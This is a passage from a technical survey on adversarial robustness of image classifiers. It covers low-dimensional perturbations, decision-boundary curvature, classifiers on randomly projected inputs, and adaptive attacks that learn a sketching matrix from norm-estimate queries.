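Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, replace $\sqrt{m/d}$ with a direct measure of alignment. Let $n(x)$ be the unit gradient of the margin at $x$, which for a linear classifier is normal to the boundary. The alignment of a subspace $S$ at $x$ is $\alpha = \|P_S\, n(x)\|_2$. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation in the subspace with budget $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction exactly when $D \le \alpha\varepsilon$. A random subspace has $\alpha \approx \sqrt{m/d}$, which gives the earlier law.

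For curved boundaries, suppose the gradient has length at least $g$ and changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance. Moving a distance $\varepsilon$ in the best direction within the subspace lowers the margin by at least $\alpha\varepsilon g$ to first order, and curvature can offset at most $\Lambda\varepsilon^2/2$ of this decrease. If $\varepsilon \le \alpha g/\Lambda$, curvature offsets at most half of the decrease, so the attack succeeds whenever $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \alpha\varepsilon/2$. For a random subspace, this argument applies to a boundary at distance $D$ only if $D\Lambda/g$ is at most about $m/(2d)$. The curvature condition of Fawzi and colleagues has the same dependence on $m/d$.

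An attacker can find a well-aligned subspace by collecting gradient directions from many images and taking the $m$ directions that capture the most of their squared length. If these capture an average share $s$, Markov's inequality implies that the alignment is below $\alpha$ for at most a share $(1-s)/(1-\alpha^2)$ of images. For example, if 30 directions capture 90%, at least 87% of images have an alignment of 0.5 or more. With flat boundaries, these images need a perturbation at most twice as long as the worst case, compared with ten times as long for 30 random directions.

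In experiments with networks that distinguish two classes, including one trained on handwritten 0s and 8s, Dohmatob and colleagues found that one direction captured far more than any other. Adding that direction to new images changed many predictions, and the share it changed rose quickly with the budget. The measured rates exceeded the lower bounds, but the researchers had calculated those bounds as if the boundary were flat. They proved the necessary conditions for curved boundaries only in networks with random hidden weights or weights that training has barely changed. The theory also covers only two classes.

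Even without alignment, perturbing a small part of the input space can be enough to fool a classifier. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, which attacked ImageNet classifiers with a success rate above 98.6% while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000. For a random subspace of that size, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is about 9.5.

### The directions that real attacks use

Real attackers choose their directions, so the law can make a classifier look safer than it is. Liu, Shi and colleagues point out in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) that, to first order, the best perturbation is a linear combination of the Jacobian's rows. The Jacobian has one row per class, so for any one image these combinations span at most $K$ dimensions, where $K$ is the number of classes (ten for CIFAR-10).

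This does not show that different images share the same few directions, and neither does their measurement of perturbation structure. They treated each perturbation as a grid of pixels and kept only the largest 20% of its singular values. The median ℓ2 length of the attacks rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. But the set of grids of that rank is still large, since specifying one for a 224-by-224-pixel image takes about 36% as many numbers as specifying an unrestricted grid.

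The attacks by Liu and colleagues give better evidence of shared directions. They trained a network to generate likely perturbation directions, using gradients from a different model and different images than those they attacked. They then used these directions in a black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs and normally tries random directions. The median length of the perturbations fell from more than 10 to about 4 or less. The method worked even when the gradients came from photographs of faces and the target classified birds.

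In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) counted the separate directions that lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest successful perturbation, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found. They found 50 such directions for every image. If the boundaries were flat, ten classes would allow at most nine (ignoring limits on pixel values), because a perturbation perpendicular to the normals of all nine boundaries never reaches any of them. The boundary of a real network must therefore curve around the image in many directions.

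The distance to the boundary also grew slowly from one direction to the next. In a conventionally trained network, perturbations of length 0.25 left 1.9% of predictions correct along the first direction and 10.5% along the tenth. At length 0.5, perturbations along each of the ten directions changed every prediction. Most random combinations of the 50 directions also met a boundary at a similar distance. However, Paiton and colleagues left out combinations whose boundary point lay outside the allowed pixel range, in some cases more than half of them, which probably makes the boundary look closer than it is.

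They found much stronger curvature within these adversarial subspaces than within random ones. This fits the close agreement with the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law that Fawzi and colleagues measured, since a random subspace largely misses the directions in which the boundary bends most. The law can thus be accurate for random subspaces even though the boundary is far from flat in the directions an attacker would choose.

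Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the inputs and flattened it. Perturbations of length 0.5 left 65% of predictions correct along the first direction and 87% along the tenth. The two kinds of training differed less in curvature in random subspaces than in adversarial ones, so tests in random directions would miss part of the improvement.

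## Classifiers that work on randomly projected inputs

An attacker who can only perturb inputs within a random subspace needs a longer perturbation. If the classifier instead receives only a random projection of each input, the attacker can use a perturbation that is shorter by the same factor. Researchers first studied projected inputs because classifiers that use them can be much easier to train and still be accurate on unperturbed inputs.

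### Robust concepts

In *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, Arriaga and Vempala (1999) wanted to explain how people learn a category from a few examples when each example contains a huge amount of information. They summarise their answer in the 2006 journal version as "more robust concepts are easier to learn".

A concept $f$ gives every point of the input space a label, +1 or −1. Scale the data so that the longest example has length 1. The concept is $\gamma$-robust if

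$$\|x - y\|_2 \ge \gamma \quad\text{whenever}\quad f(x) \ne f(y),$$

where $x$ is any example that can occur and $y$ is any point at all. This is the definition as Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, restate it. No perturbation shorter than $\gamma$ changes an example's true label, so a classifier that computed $f$ exactly would resist every ℓ2 attack with a budget below $\gamma$. A learned classifier only approximates $f$, however, and may have its boundary somewhere else.

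The simplest case is a half-space, where $f(x)$ is the sign of $w \cdot x$ for a unit vector $w$. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w \cdot x|$, so robustness means $|w \cdot x| \ge \gamma$ for every example. We assume from here on that all examples have length 1, so $w \cdot x$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$.

Let $R$ be an $r \times d$ matrix of independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance $1/r$, so that $Rx$ is the usual Gaussian sketch. Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, states the main theorem as follows. If $r$ is of order

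$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\beta\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ some half-space in the $r$-dimensional space classifies all but a share $\beta$ of the projected examples correctly, with a margin of at least $\gamma/2$. The input dimension $d$ does not appear.

To prove this, try $Rw$ as the weight vector. Kakade, in *Dimensionality Reduction and Learning*, derives the necessary bound on inner products from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound on lengths:

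$$\Pr\big[\,|Rw \cdot Rx - w \cdot x| \ge \eta\,\big] \le 4\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\eta^2-\eta^3)\,r}{4}\Big).$$

Both vectors have length 1, so $\eta$ is an absolute error. With $\eta = \gamma/2$, the projected score of each example keeps its sign and has absolute value at least $\gamma/2$, except with a small probability. If $r is chosen so that this probability is at most $\beta\delta$, the expected share of failing examples is also at most $\beta\delta$, and by Markov's inequality the share exceeds $\beta$ with probability at most $\delta$.

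A learner doesn't know $w$, but it can project the training examples and run the perceptron algorithm on the sketches. The perceptron starts with zero weights and, after each mistake, adds the misclassified example multiplied by its label to the weights. As Blum recalls, it makes at most $1/\gamma^2$ mistakes on examples with margin $\gamma$, so halving the margin raises the limit about fourfold. The number of training examples needed depends on $r$, and therefore on $\gamma$ but not on $d$.

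The perceptron can also reduce the dimension without a random matrix, because its weight vector is a sum of the few examples it got wrong. *On the Perceptron's Compression* (2018) connects this fact with Arriaga and Vempala's robust concepts.

With $\beta = \delta = 0.01$, the inner-product bound requires about 900 dimensions for $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 4,700 for $\gamma = 0.2$. The second figure exceeds the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, but in practice fewer dimensions often suffice. At $r = 100$, the projected score of an example with $w \cdot x = 0.2$ has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, so $Rw$ misclassifies it about 2.5% of the time.

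The margin has to be large relative to the length of the examples. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) shows this with four points in the plane, two at $(\pm a, 1)$ with one label and two at $(\pm a, -1)$ with the other. Every point is at distance 1 from the horizontal boundary for any $a$, but a projection onto a random line separates the two labels with probability 50% if $a = 1$ and only about 6% if $a = 10$. The error bounds in Kaban and Durrant's *Structure from Randomness in Halfspace Learning with the Zero-One Loss* likewise depend on the cosines between the classifier and the inputs.

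Robustness also helps less with more complicated concepts. Patel and Vempala's algorithm for learning an intersection of $k$ half-spaces has a running time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt d}$ when $k$ is polynomial in $d$ and the margin is not too small. Earlier methods took time exponential in $d$ in this case. Known lower bounds for a broad class of algorithms nearly match the new running time, so a margin alone probably does not make these concepts easy to learn.

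In *Visual Categorization with Random Projection*, Arriaga, Rutter and colleagues tested the idea on 48 students. The students saw one example from each of two unfamiliar categories, then sorted 16 more images. Shrinking the images with random weights, in some cases from 500 by 500 pixels to 6 by 6, caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but with 16 students per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. Both the students and simple neural networks did better on images further from the boundary between the categories.

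### How far an informed attacker can stretch a perturbation

A classifier trained on sketches of a robust concept may still be vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations much shorter than $\gamma/2$, even though the projection approximately preserves distances and keeps half of the margin.

This is correct for a perturbation $v$ that someone fixes before drawing the matrix. The length of $Rv$ is then within about 7% of the length of $v$ in a typical draw with $r = 100$. But the lemma requires vectors that don't depend on the matrix, and an attacker who knows $R$ can choose one that does. The largest factor by which $R$ stretches any vector is its largest singular value, which for a big Gaussian matrix is about

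$$1 + \sqrt{d/r}.$$

For CIFAR-10 and $r = 100$, this is 6.5. The matrix sends 2,972 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero and stretches every vector in the remaining 100-dimensional subspace, its row space, by a factor of about 4.5 to 6.5. A perturbation fixed in advance has only about 18% of its length in the row space, and the matrix stretches that part about 5.5 times, back to roughly the original length. An attacker who knows the matrix can put the whole perturbation in the row space, so that all of it is stretched.

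The cost is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier. The derivation below does not come from a published paper, but it needs only standard properties of Gaussian vectors. The classifier applies the weights $Rw$ to the sketch $Rx$, so its score is

$$Rw \cdot Rx = u \cdot x, \qquad u = R^\top R\, w.$$

The vector $u$ contains the classifier's effective weights on the original input. Because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual, an ℓ2 attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower this classifier's score by up to $\varepsilon\|u\|_2$, but the original classifier's score by only $\varepsilon$.

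To find the length of $u$, write the rows of $R$ as $g_j/\sqrt r$ with standard Gaussian vectors $g_j$, and split each into a part along $w$ and a part $h_j$ perpendicular to it, $g_j = z_j w + h_j$. Then

$$u = \Big(\frac1r\sum_j z_j^2\Big)\,w + \frac1r\sum_j z_j h_j.$$

The coefficient of $w$ has mean 1 and variance $2/r$, so its mean square is $1 + 2/r$. In the second sum, the $r$ terms are independent and have mean zero, and each $z_j h_j$ has mean squared length $d-1$. The mean squared length of that part is therefore $(d-1)/r$. Adding the two gives

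$$E\|u\|_2^2 = 1 + \frac{d+1}{r}.$$

For $d = 3{,}072$ and $r = 100$, the root-mean-square length of $u$ is 5.6. Shi and colleagues prove that the mean of $Rw \cdot Rx$ is $w \cdot x$, so projection preserves the clean score on average. But the safe radius, $u \cdot x/\|u\|_2$, falls by a factor of about 5.6, so an example at distance 0.2 from the original boundary is typically only about 0.036 from the new one.

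The projection has in effect added a random vector of length 5.5 to the weights. This vector hardly changes the score of a clean input, which is nearly perpendicular to it, but an attacker can move the input straight along it. An attacker who knows $w$ but not $R$ would move the input in the direction opposite to $w$ and lower the score by about $\varepsilon$, while one who also knows $R$ can lower it by $5.6\,\varepsilon$.

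| Projection dimension, CIFAR-10 | Typical loss of radius, linear classifier | Largest stretch of any perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3,072 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the projection does not reduce the dimension, but the radius still falls by a factor of 1.4 because a square Gaussian matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others.

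The damage from ℓ∞ attacks depends on the original weights. If all the weights in $w$ have equal size, the ℓ1 norm rises by a factor of about 4.5 at $r = 100$. If $w$ has a single nonzero weight, the ℓ1 norm rises from 1 to about 245, because the added vector spreads over all 3,072 coordinates.

No classifier on the sketches can avoid this problem. Take two images $x$ and $x'$ from different classes, and let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the row space of $R$. The input $x + P(x'-x)$ has the same sketch as $x'$, so every classifier that receives only the sketch must assign these two inputs the same class. If the images were chosen independently of $R$, the perturbation $P(x'-x)$ is about $\sqrt{r/d}$ times as long as the difference between them, or 18% for CIFAR-10 at $r = 100$.

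For MNIST, where the two closest digit images are 3.24 apart, the factor at $r = 100$ is 0.36. A classifier on the sketches could not guarantee a radius above about 0.58 for both images (ignoring limits on pixel values). Without the projection, the limit is 1.62.

Keeping the matrix secret would block these attacks only for as long as nobody could infer it from the classifier's answers.

### Robust memorisation with an orthogonal projection

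One could instead use an orthogonal projection, which gives an input's coordinates in a random $r$-dimensional subspace without rescaling them. It never lengthens a perturbation, but it shrinks the distances between images by about $\sqrt{r/d}$, so the ratio of perturbation length to distance is no better.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, use such projections to study how large a ReLU network must be to memorise $N$ training points robustly, which means giving the right label to each point and to everything within $\varepsilon$ of it. Let $\rho$ be $\varepsilon$ divided by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. At $\rho = 1$ the balls around the closest such pair touch, so a continuous network can memorise the points robustly only if $\rho < 1$.

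In their construction, the first layer projects the data to $r$ dimensions and the later layers memorise the projected balls. The balls keep their radius while their centres move closer together, and they stay disjoint if

$$\rho \le \frac25\sqrt{\frac rd}.$$

This guarantee holds against an attacker who knows every weight, because it covers every point of every ball. But for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images and $r = 100$, it reaches only $\rho = 0.07$. Reaching $\rho = 0.2$ takes 768 dimensions, provided this is also enough for the lemma to preserve distances among all $N$ points.

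Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require a first hidden layer of width at least $\rho^2\min(N-1, d)$, whether or not its weights are random. Their example has the origin in one class and the $d$ coordinate unit vectors in the other. If the first layer has $r$ units, it sends a subspace of at least $d - r$ dimensions to zero. The squared distances from the unit vectors to that subspace add up to at most $r$, so at least one unit vector lies within $\sqrt{r/d}$ of it. Perturbing that unit vector and the origin by half that distance each can then give them identical first-layer outputs. Robust memorisation therefore requires $\rho \le \sqrt{r/d}$, or $r \ge \rho^2 d$.

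The necessary and sufficient widths thus both grow like $\rho^2 d$ when $N$ exceeds $d$, up to logarithmic factors, so strong compression is possible only when the perturbations are small. For very small $\rho$, below $1/(5N\sqrt d)$, robust memorisation takes about as many parameters as ordinary memorisation, on the order of $\sqrt N$. These results concern only the training points, and a network that memorises them robustly may still misclassify new images.

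### Ensembles of projected classifiers

Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi (2021), in *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness*, tested projected inputs as a defence. They start with a trained network, draw several Gaussian matrices and train a new network on the inputs projected by each matrix. The ensemble adds the class probabilities from the original and new networks and chooses the class with the highest total.

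Their second method trains one network on full images and penalises the gradient of the loss. One version evaluates the gradient at images projected and then mapped back to full size. The other projects the gradient and penalises its squared length. Since a Gaussian projection preserves squared length on average, this second version amounts to an ordinary gradient penalty with added noise. It saves no computation, because the full gradient must be computed before it can be projected.

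The table shows accuracy on MNIST under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The sign attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation. The projection sizes appear to be side lengths of square images, so size 8 would mean 64 dimensions and size 20 would mean 400.

| Network | Clean | Sign attack | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
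|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 34.8% | 29.0% |
| Trained on PGD images | 99.1% | 44.6% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Ensemble, 6 projections, size 8 | 97.7% | 59.7% | 53.7% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| Ensemble, 15 projections, size 8 | 97.5% | 64.8% | 60.3% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Ensemble, 15 projections, size 20 | 98.4% | 57.9% | 55.6% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Gradient penalty at projected images | 97.5% | 69.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 92.0% |

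These figures are weak evidence of robustness to an informed attacker. Carbone and colleagues computed every perturbation against the undefended network and then tested the defended networks on the same perturbed images. The attacker knew neither the defended networks nor the projection matrices, so the perturbations were independent of the matrices, and projection does not lengthen such perturbations. The ensemble's matrices stay fixed after training, so an attacker who had them could compute gradients through the whole ensemble, but the experiments include no such adaptive attack. The penalty redraws its matrices at every training step, but the finished network contains no randomness.

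The comparison with adversarial training has a similar weakness. The adversarially trained networks appear to have learned from perturbations computed once against the undefended network, whereas standard adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the weights change. This would explain why the network trained on PGD images classified 99% of them correctly but only 45% of images made with the simpler sign attack.

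On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with 12 projections of size 8 classified 58.8% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly, compared with none for the undefended network, but accuracy on clean images fell from 76.5% to 63.0%. One network with the gradient penalty was slightly more accurate on DeepFool images (57.9%) than on clean ones (57.1%). The DeepFool perturbations evidently had almost no effect on that network, so they were a weak test of its robustness.

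Using several projections should help even against an informed attacker. For linear classifiers with weights $R_j w$, averaging the scores from $p$ independent projections is equivalent to using one projection to $pr$ dimensions. With $d = 784$, a single projection to 64 dimensions reduces the safe radius by a factor of 3.6, while averaging 15 of them reduces it by a factor of only 1.3. That is still worse than not projecting, and the calculation assumes linear classifiers, while the networks in the ensemble are nonlinear.

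### Random filters redrawn after the attack

In *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023), Dong and Xu try a design in which the attacker knows everything except the next random draw. They use convolutional networks, whose layers apply small weight patterns, called filters, to every patch of an image. They replace three quarters of the first layer's filters with Gaussian ones, redrawn each time the network runs. They train the other filters and all later layers as usual.

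Dong and Xu use an extension of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma to argue that similarities between images are preserved whichever random filters are drawn, which lets the later layers work with filters that weren't used in training. The lemma isn't used for compression here, because with the usual 3-by-3 filters, a patch of a colour image has 27 values, fewer than the 48 random filters in their smaller network.

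At each step of adversarial training, PGD attacks the network with one draw of the filters, and training then updates the weights on the perturbed images with a new draw. Testing also uses one draw for the attack and another for the prediction. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All four networks were trained adversarially, and two of them add random noise to the features or multiply the features by it.

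| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 81.8% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Additive noise | 81.2% | 57.6% | 62.3% |
| Multiplicative noise | 83.2% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Random filters | 83.8% | 61.3% | 64.4% |

Under PGD, the random filters gained 9.1 percentage points over the network without randomness, but multiplicative noise alone gained 7.3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from redrawing random values between the attack and the prediction, and less from random projection itself. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and 50 steps of PGD, the random filters reached 55.4%, compared with 47.0% for the best other defence listed.

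The proportion of random filters also matters. Making every filter in the first layer random lowered clean accuracy to 73.6%, while making only a tenth of them random lowered accuracy under PGD to 58.3%. Random filters in deeper layers gave less protection.

The AutoAttack results call for caution because this set of attacks should do at least as much damage as PGD, as it does to the network without randomness, but it did less to all three random networks. In a larger network with random filters, accuracy was 63.7% under PGD and 68.7% under AutoAttack. The most likely explanation is that AutoAttack finds perturbations for one random draw that fail on the next, in which case the higher accuracy reflects a failure of the attack.

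An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many draws and look for a perturbation that works against most of them. Dong and Xu do not include this attack in their main experiments. They tried up to 100 steps of PGD, which barely changed the results. But extra steps against a single draw only fit the perturbation more closely to filters that the network is about to discard.

Suppose the linear classifier from before redraws $R$ after each attack, again with $d = 3{,}072$ and $r = 100$. An attacker who moves the input against the effective weights $u$ of one draw lowers the score under the next by only about $\varepsilon/5.6$, because two independent draws of $u$ share little except their component along $w$. But the average of $u$ over many draws approaches $w$, and moving against this average lowers the score by about $\varepsilon$. Averaging 31 draws is enough to lower it by about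 $0.7\varepsilon$. A test that used only single-draw attacks would therefore overstate this classifier's safe radius more than fivefold. The factor could be much smaller for a deep network with random filters, since its filters do not compress the image and its later layers are fixed, but only an attack that averages over draws would measure it.

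## Attacks on the random projection itself

An attacker who knows a random projection can choose an input that it stretches or sends to zero. Keeping the matrix secret only delays this, because anyone who can request norm estimates and choose each new vector based on earlier answers can gradually learn where the matrix fails. Research on data streams has largely settled how many queries this takes. Certified training raises a related problem without any attacker, because the weights change in response to estimates of their own norms.

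### Guarantees for each vector and for all vectors

Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A "for each" guarantee means that a random matrix works with high probability for any one vector fixed in advance. A "for all" guarantee means that a single matrix works for every vector at once.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma rests on a "for each" guarantee, which the union bound extends to long lists of vectors. By the earlier tail bound, 500 Gaussian projections estimate the squared lengths of 5.6 million vectors, all to within 50%, with 99% probability. With 1,000 projections, the list can have $6 \times 10^{15}$ vectors. Someone who chooses vectors without using the estimates will almost never find one whose estimate is off by more than 50%.

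A projection to fewer dimensions can't preserve the norm of every vector, because it sends some nonzero vectors to zero. The zero vector also projects to zero, so no formula can recover every vector's norm from its projection.

### Learning the matrix from its answers

A simple attack in Woodruff and Zhou (2026), *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, uses the length estimates computed from the projection to find a vector whose length the projection distorts. The projection matrix has random signs as entries, scaled so that every column has length 1. The attacker starts with the zero vector and goes through the coordinates in order, setting each to 1 only if this raises the estimate by an unusually large amount.

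In a simplified version, the attacker keeps every coordinate that raises the squared estimate by at least 1, the amount it adds to the true squared length. The columns for these coordinates point roughly the same way as the current sketch, so the sketch grows faster than the input. For $r = 100$ and $d = 3{,}072$, a rough calculation gives a vector with about 1,536 ones, whose true length is 39 and whose estimated length is about 142.

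This attack assumes that the responder returns the length of the sketch. Hardt and Woodruff proved that other ways of answering fail too. Their attacker only asks whether a vector is shorter than 1 or longer than some $B$, and either answer is acceptable if the length is between 1 and $B$.

The attacker sends random Gaussian vectors. Only the part of a vector that lies in the matrix's row space affects the sketch, so the responder tends to answer "long" when that part is longer than usual. The effect is tiny. For a suitable scale of the Gaussian vectors, the squared length of that part averages at least $1/(4B)$ higher among the vectors the responder calls long, while its overall mean is at least $r$.

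The attacker then collects many vectors that got the answer "long" and finds the direction in which they extend furthest as a group. This direction lies almost entirely in the row space. In the next round, the attacker asks only about vectors perpendicular to it, plus a little noise to hide the approximation, so the responder has one fewer useful dimension. After at most $r$ rounds, so few dimensions remain that the responder gets a constant share of the answers wrong.

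The number of questions is polynomial in $r$ and $B$, and the attack works unless $r$ is almost as large as $d$. It also runs in polynomial time, so cryptography that only resists polynomial-time attackers offers no protection.

### Why about r² questions are enough

Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *The Cost of Compression*, reduced the number of questions to about $r^2$. Their responder may know the matrix, the attacker's method and the distribution of the questions, but sees each input only through its sketch. Each question is a vector

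$$v = w\,e_h + c\,z,$$

where $e_h$ is a coordinate unit vector, $w$ is a random number near 1 and $c$ is a small constant. The noise $z$ is Gaussian, spread over many other coordinates, with length close to 1. Because the noise has nearly the same length every time, asking whether $v$ is long amounts to asking whether $w$ is large. The responder answers $s = +1$ for long and $s = -1$ for short.

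The best estimate of $w$ from the sketch is $w + c\,\Delta(z)$, where the error $\Delta(z)$ is a linear function of the noise. For a Gaussian matrix, $\Delta(z)$ is normal with mean 0 and variance about $1/r$, and no other matrix gives a much smaller error for most choices of $h$. The responder can't separate $w$ from this error, so it answers $+1$ slightly more often when $\Delta(z)$ is positive.

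The attacker therefore adds up $s z$ over all the questions and scales the sum to length 1. Let $\eta$ be the relative difference in length that the responder has to detect. The values of $w$ spread over a range of about $\eta$, so a small error $\Delta$ changes the answer with probability proportional to $\Delta/\eta$. The mean of $s\Delta(z)$ is then of order $1/(\eta r)$, the variance divided by $\eta$. Since $\Delta$ is linear, its value for the sum after $q$ questions is about $q/(\eta r)$. The sum itself has length of only about $\sqrt q$, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. After scaling,

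$$\Delta(z_{\text{adv}}) \approx \frac{q/(\eta r)}{\sqrt q} = \frac{\sqrt q}{\eta r}.$$

A typical noise vector of length 1 has an error of about $1/\sqrt r$. The attacker's vector has an error of order 1 once $q$ reaches about $\eta^2 r^2$, and the best estimator then mistakes noise for signal. (The theorem as printed has $\eta^{-2}$ in place of $\eta^2$, but the last inequality of its proof gives $\eta^2$, and so does later work.)

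The attacker can prepare all the questions in advance and needs the answers only to build the final vector. The theorem guarantees that either a constant share of the answers were wrong or the final vector defeats the estimator that is best for this distribution of questions. A responder that used a different estimator might still answer correctly on the final vector.

### Simulations and added noise

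Ahmadian and colleagues tested a simplified attack, with $w$ fixed at 1, on Gaussian and random-sign matrices with $r$ between 100 and 1,000. They drew 20 new matrices for each setting. The ratio of estimated to true length rose roughly with the square root of the number of questions, in line with the theory, and more slowly for larger $r$. The proof requires $d$ to be at least of order $r^2$, but the attack worked when $d$ was only two to five times $r$. It also worked on an estimator that takes the median of several averages, which the theory does not cover.

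They then added normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the squared estimate. This made the estimator less accurate on ordinary vectors but slowed the attack. A rough calculation for Gaussian matrices shows by how much. Without added noise, the squared estimate varies from question to question with variance about $6/r$. Adding noise raises this to $6/r + \sigma^2$, which weakens the link between the answers and the matrix, and the attacker needs

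$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2 r}{6}$$

times as many questions. For $\sigma = 0.4$, this factor is 3.7 at $r = 100$ and 28 at $r = 1{,}000$. Without noise, the simplified attack takes a number of questions proportional to $r$, so noise of a fixed size raises the number to order $r^2$. It delays the attack but doesn't stop it.

### The limit for a fixed matrix

*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) closed the gap in the 2025 theorem. For any fixed matrix with $d > 40r$, its attack makes the responder itself err on nearly half the questions in some round. No attack could guarantee errors on more than half, because the questions are yes-or-no and a responder can always answer at random.

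The attack uses the same kind of question but, between rounds, increases the noise in directions that correlated with the answers. The noise becomes harder to distinguish from the signal, though its overall length stays nearly constant. If the responder keeps answering accurately, its answers help the attacker find a distribution on which no responder could be accurate. All the questions fit on $40r + 1$ coordinates, so an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image has enough for $r$ up to 76.

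The attack comes close to what known defences can withstand. The simplest defence is to keep a separate sketch for each question, but *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) points out that the total size then grows in proportion to the number of questions. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a method by Avinatan Hassidim and colleagues that answers $q$ questions with only about $\sqrt q$ sketches. It combines estimates from several sketches to limit how much each answer reveals about any one of them. The table gives orders of magnitude, without constants or logarithmic factors.

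| Method | Number of questions | r = 10,000, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence: separate sketches | $\eta^2 r$ | 100 |
| Defence: about √q shared sketches | $\eta^4 r^2$ | 10,000 |
| Attack by Cohen and Stemmer | $r + \eta^2 r^2$ | 1,000,000 |

Cohen and Stemmer also show that a responder that keeps track of earlier questions can withstand about $\eta^2 r^2$ questions if $r$ is at least of order $1/\eta^4$. In that range, the number of questions the attack needs matches the number the responder can withstand, up to logarithmic factors.

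These theorems concern norm estimates, so they don't directly cover a classifier that receives projected inputs. But the attacks need only one-bit answers, and a classifier's predictions also reveal information about its projection matrix.

### Integer data

Data streams usually consist of counts, such as the number of packets sent to each internet address. The attack by Hardt and Woodruff doesn't directly apply to counts, because it uses real-valued Gaussian vectors, and rounding them destroys the symmetry that the proof needs. With integers, one row of the matrix can store several coordinates exactly. If three counts are all below 1,000, the number $x_1 + 1{,}000\,x_2 + 1{,}000{,}000\,x_3$ determines all of them. A theorem for integers therefore has to limit the size of the matrix's entries.

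In *Lifting Linear Sketches*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an attack from integer-valued versions of Gaussian vectors. They proved that no integer sketch much shorter than the data can safely estimate any ℓp norm in a stream with insertions and deletions.

Algorithms that draw new random numbers as the stream proceeds can avoid this result. In July 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues gave such algorithms for every $p$ from 0 to 2 in *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem*, with memory that grows only as a power of $\log d$ for a fixed accuracy. In November 2026, the same group improved the ℓ2 case in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, showing that a fixed sketch of about $1/\eta^2$ bits can answer about $1/\eta^2$ adaptively chosen questions about integer vectors. This matches the attack,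 since $\eta^2 r^2 = 1/\eta^2$ when $r = 1/\eta^2$.

A stream can require far more answers than that. The November algorithm therefore starts new sketches along the way and uses older ones to check their estimates, correcting them only when they are clearly wrong. It can't just switch to a new sketch, because the earlier data are gone. A network's weights remain available, so a training program can project them again with a new matrix at any time.

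### A conjecture about image classifiers

Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples in image classifiers may arise in a similar way. Many attacks combine small perturbations that each push the output slightly in the same direction. Image networks also have large linear parts, especially in the early layers, where such effects could accumulate. If this explanation is right, noise unknown to the attacker might make classifiers more robust.

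This is a conjecture, and their experiments include no image classifiers. Accumulation alone is a plausible explanation, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already used it to explain adversarial examples in linear models. The role of compression is more doubtful. The attacks on sketches depend on having fewer measurements than coordinates, but the first layer of an image network often produces more numbers than it receives. A linear classifier that receives every input coordinate can also be vulnerable to tiny perturbations. The attack's success on sketches is therefore only weak evidence about what causes adversarial examples in images.

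### Training against the estimate

Woodruff and Zhou note that the same dependence can arise by accident when an optimisation procedure reuses a random subroutine. Training with a penalty on estimated norms is a clear example. Gradient descent uses the derivative of the estimate, which depends directly on the matrix, and this gives more information than the attackers above have.

Suppose training can change a vector $a$ freely and uses the same Gaussian matrix $G$ throughout. The squared estimate is $\|Ga\|_2^2/r$, and its gradient is

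$$\frac{2}{r}\,G^\top G a.$$

This gradient always lies in the row space of $G$, so training changes only the part of $a$ that lies there. With $r = 50$ and $d = 3{,}072$, that part initially accounts for about 1.6% of the squared length of $a$. Removing it reduces the estimate to zero but shortens $a$ by only 0.8%. Training a real network can't adjust each vector as freely, because the same weights determine the vectors for many units and images, but it still favors reducing the estimate in this way.

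If training draws a new matrix at each step, the average of $G^\top G/r$ is the identity matrix and the average gradient is $2a$. Gradient descent on this average shrinks $a$ in every direction. Wong and colleagues' algorithm draws new Cauchy matrices each time it runs, so their training is also protected against fitting to one fixed matrix.

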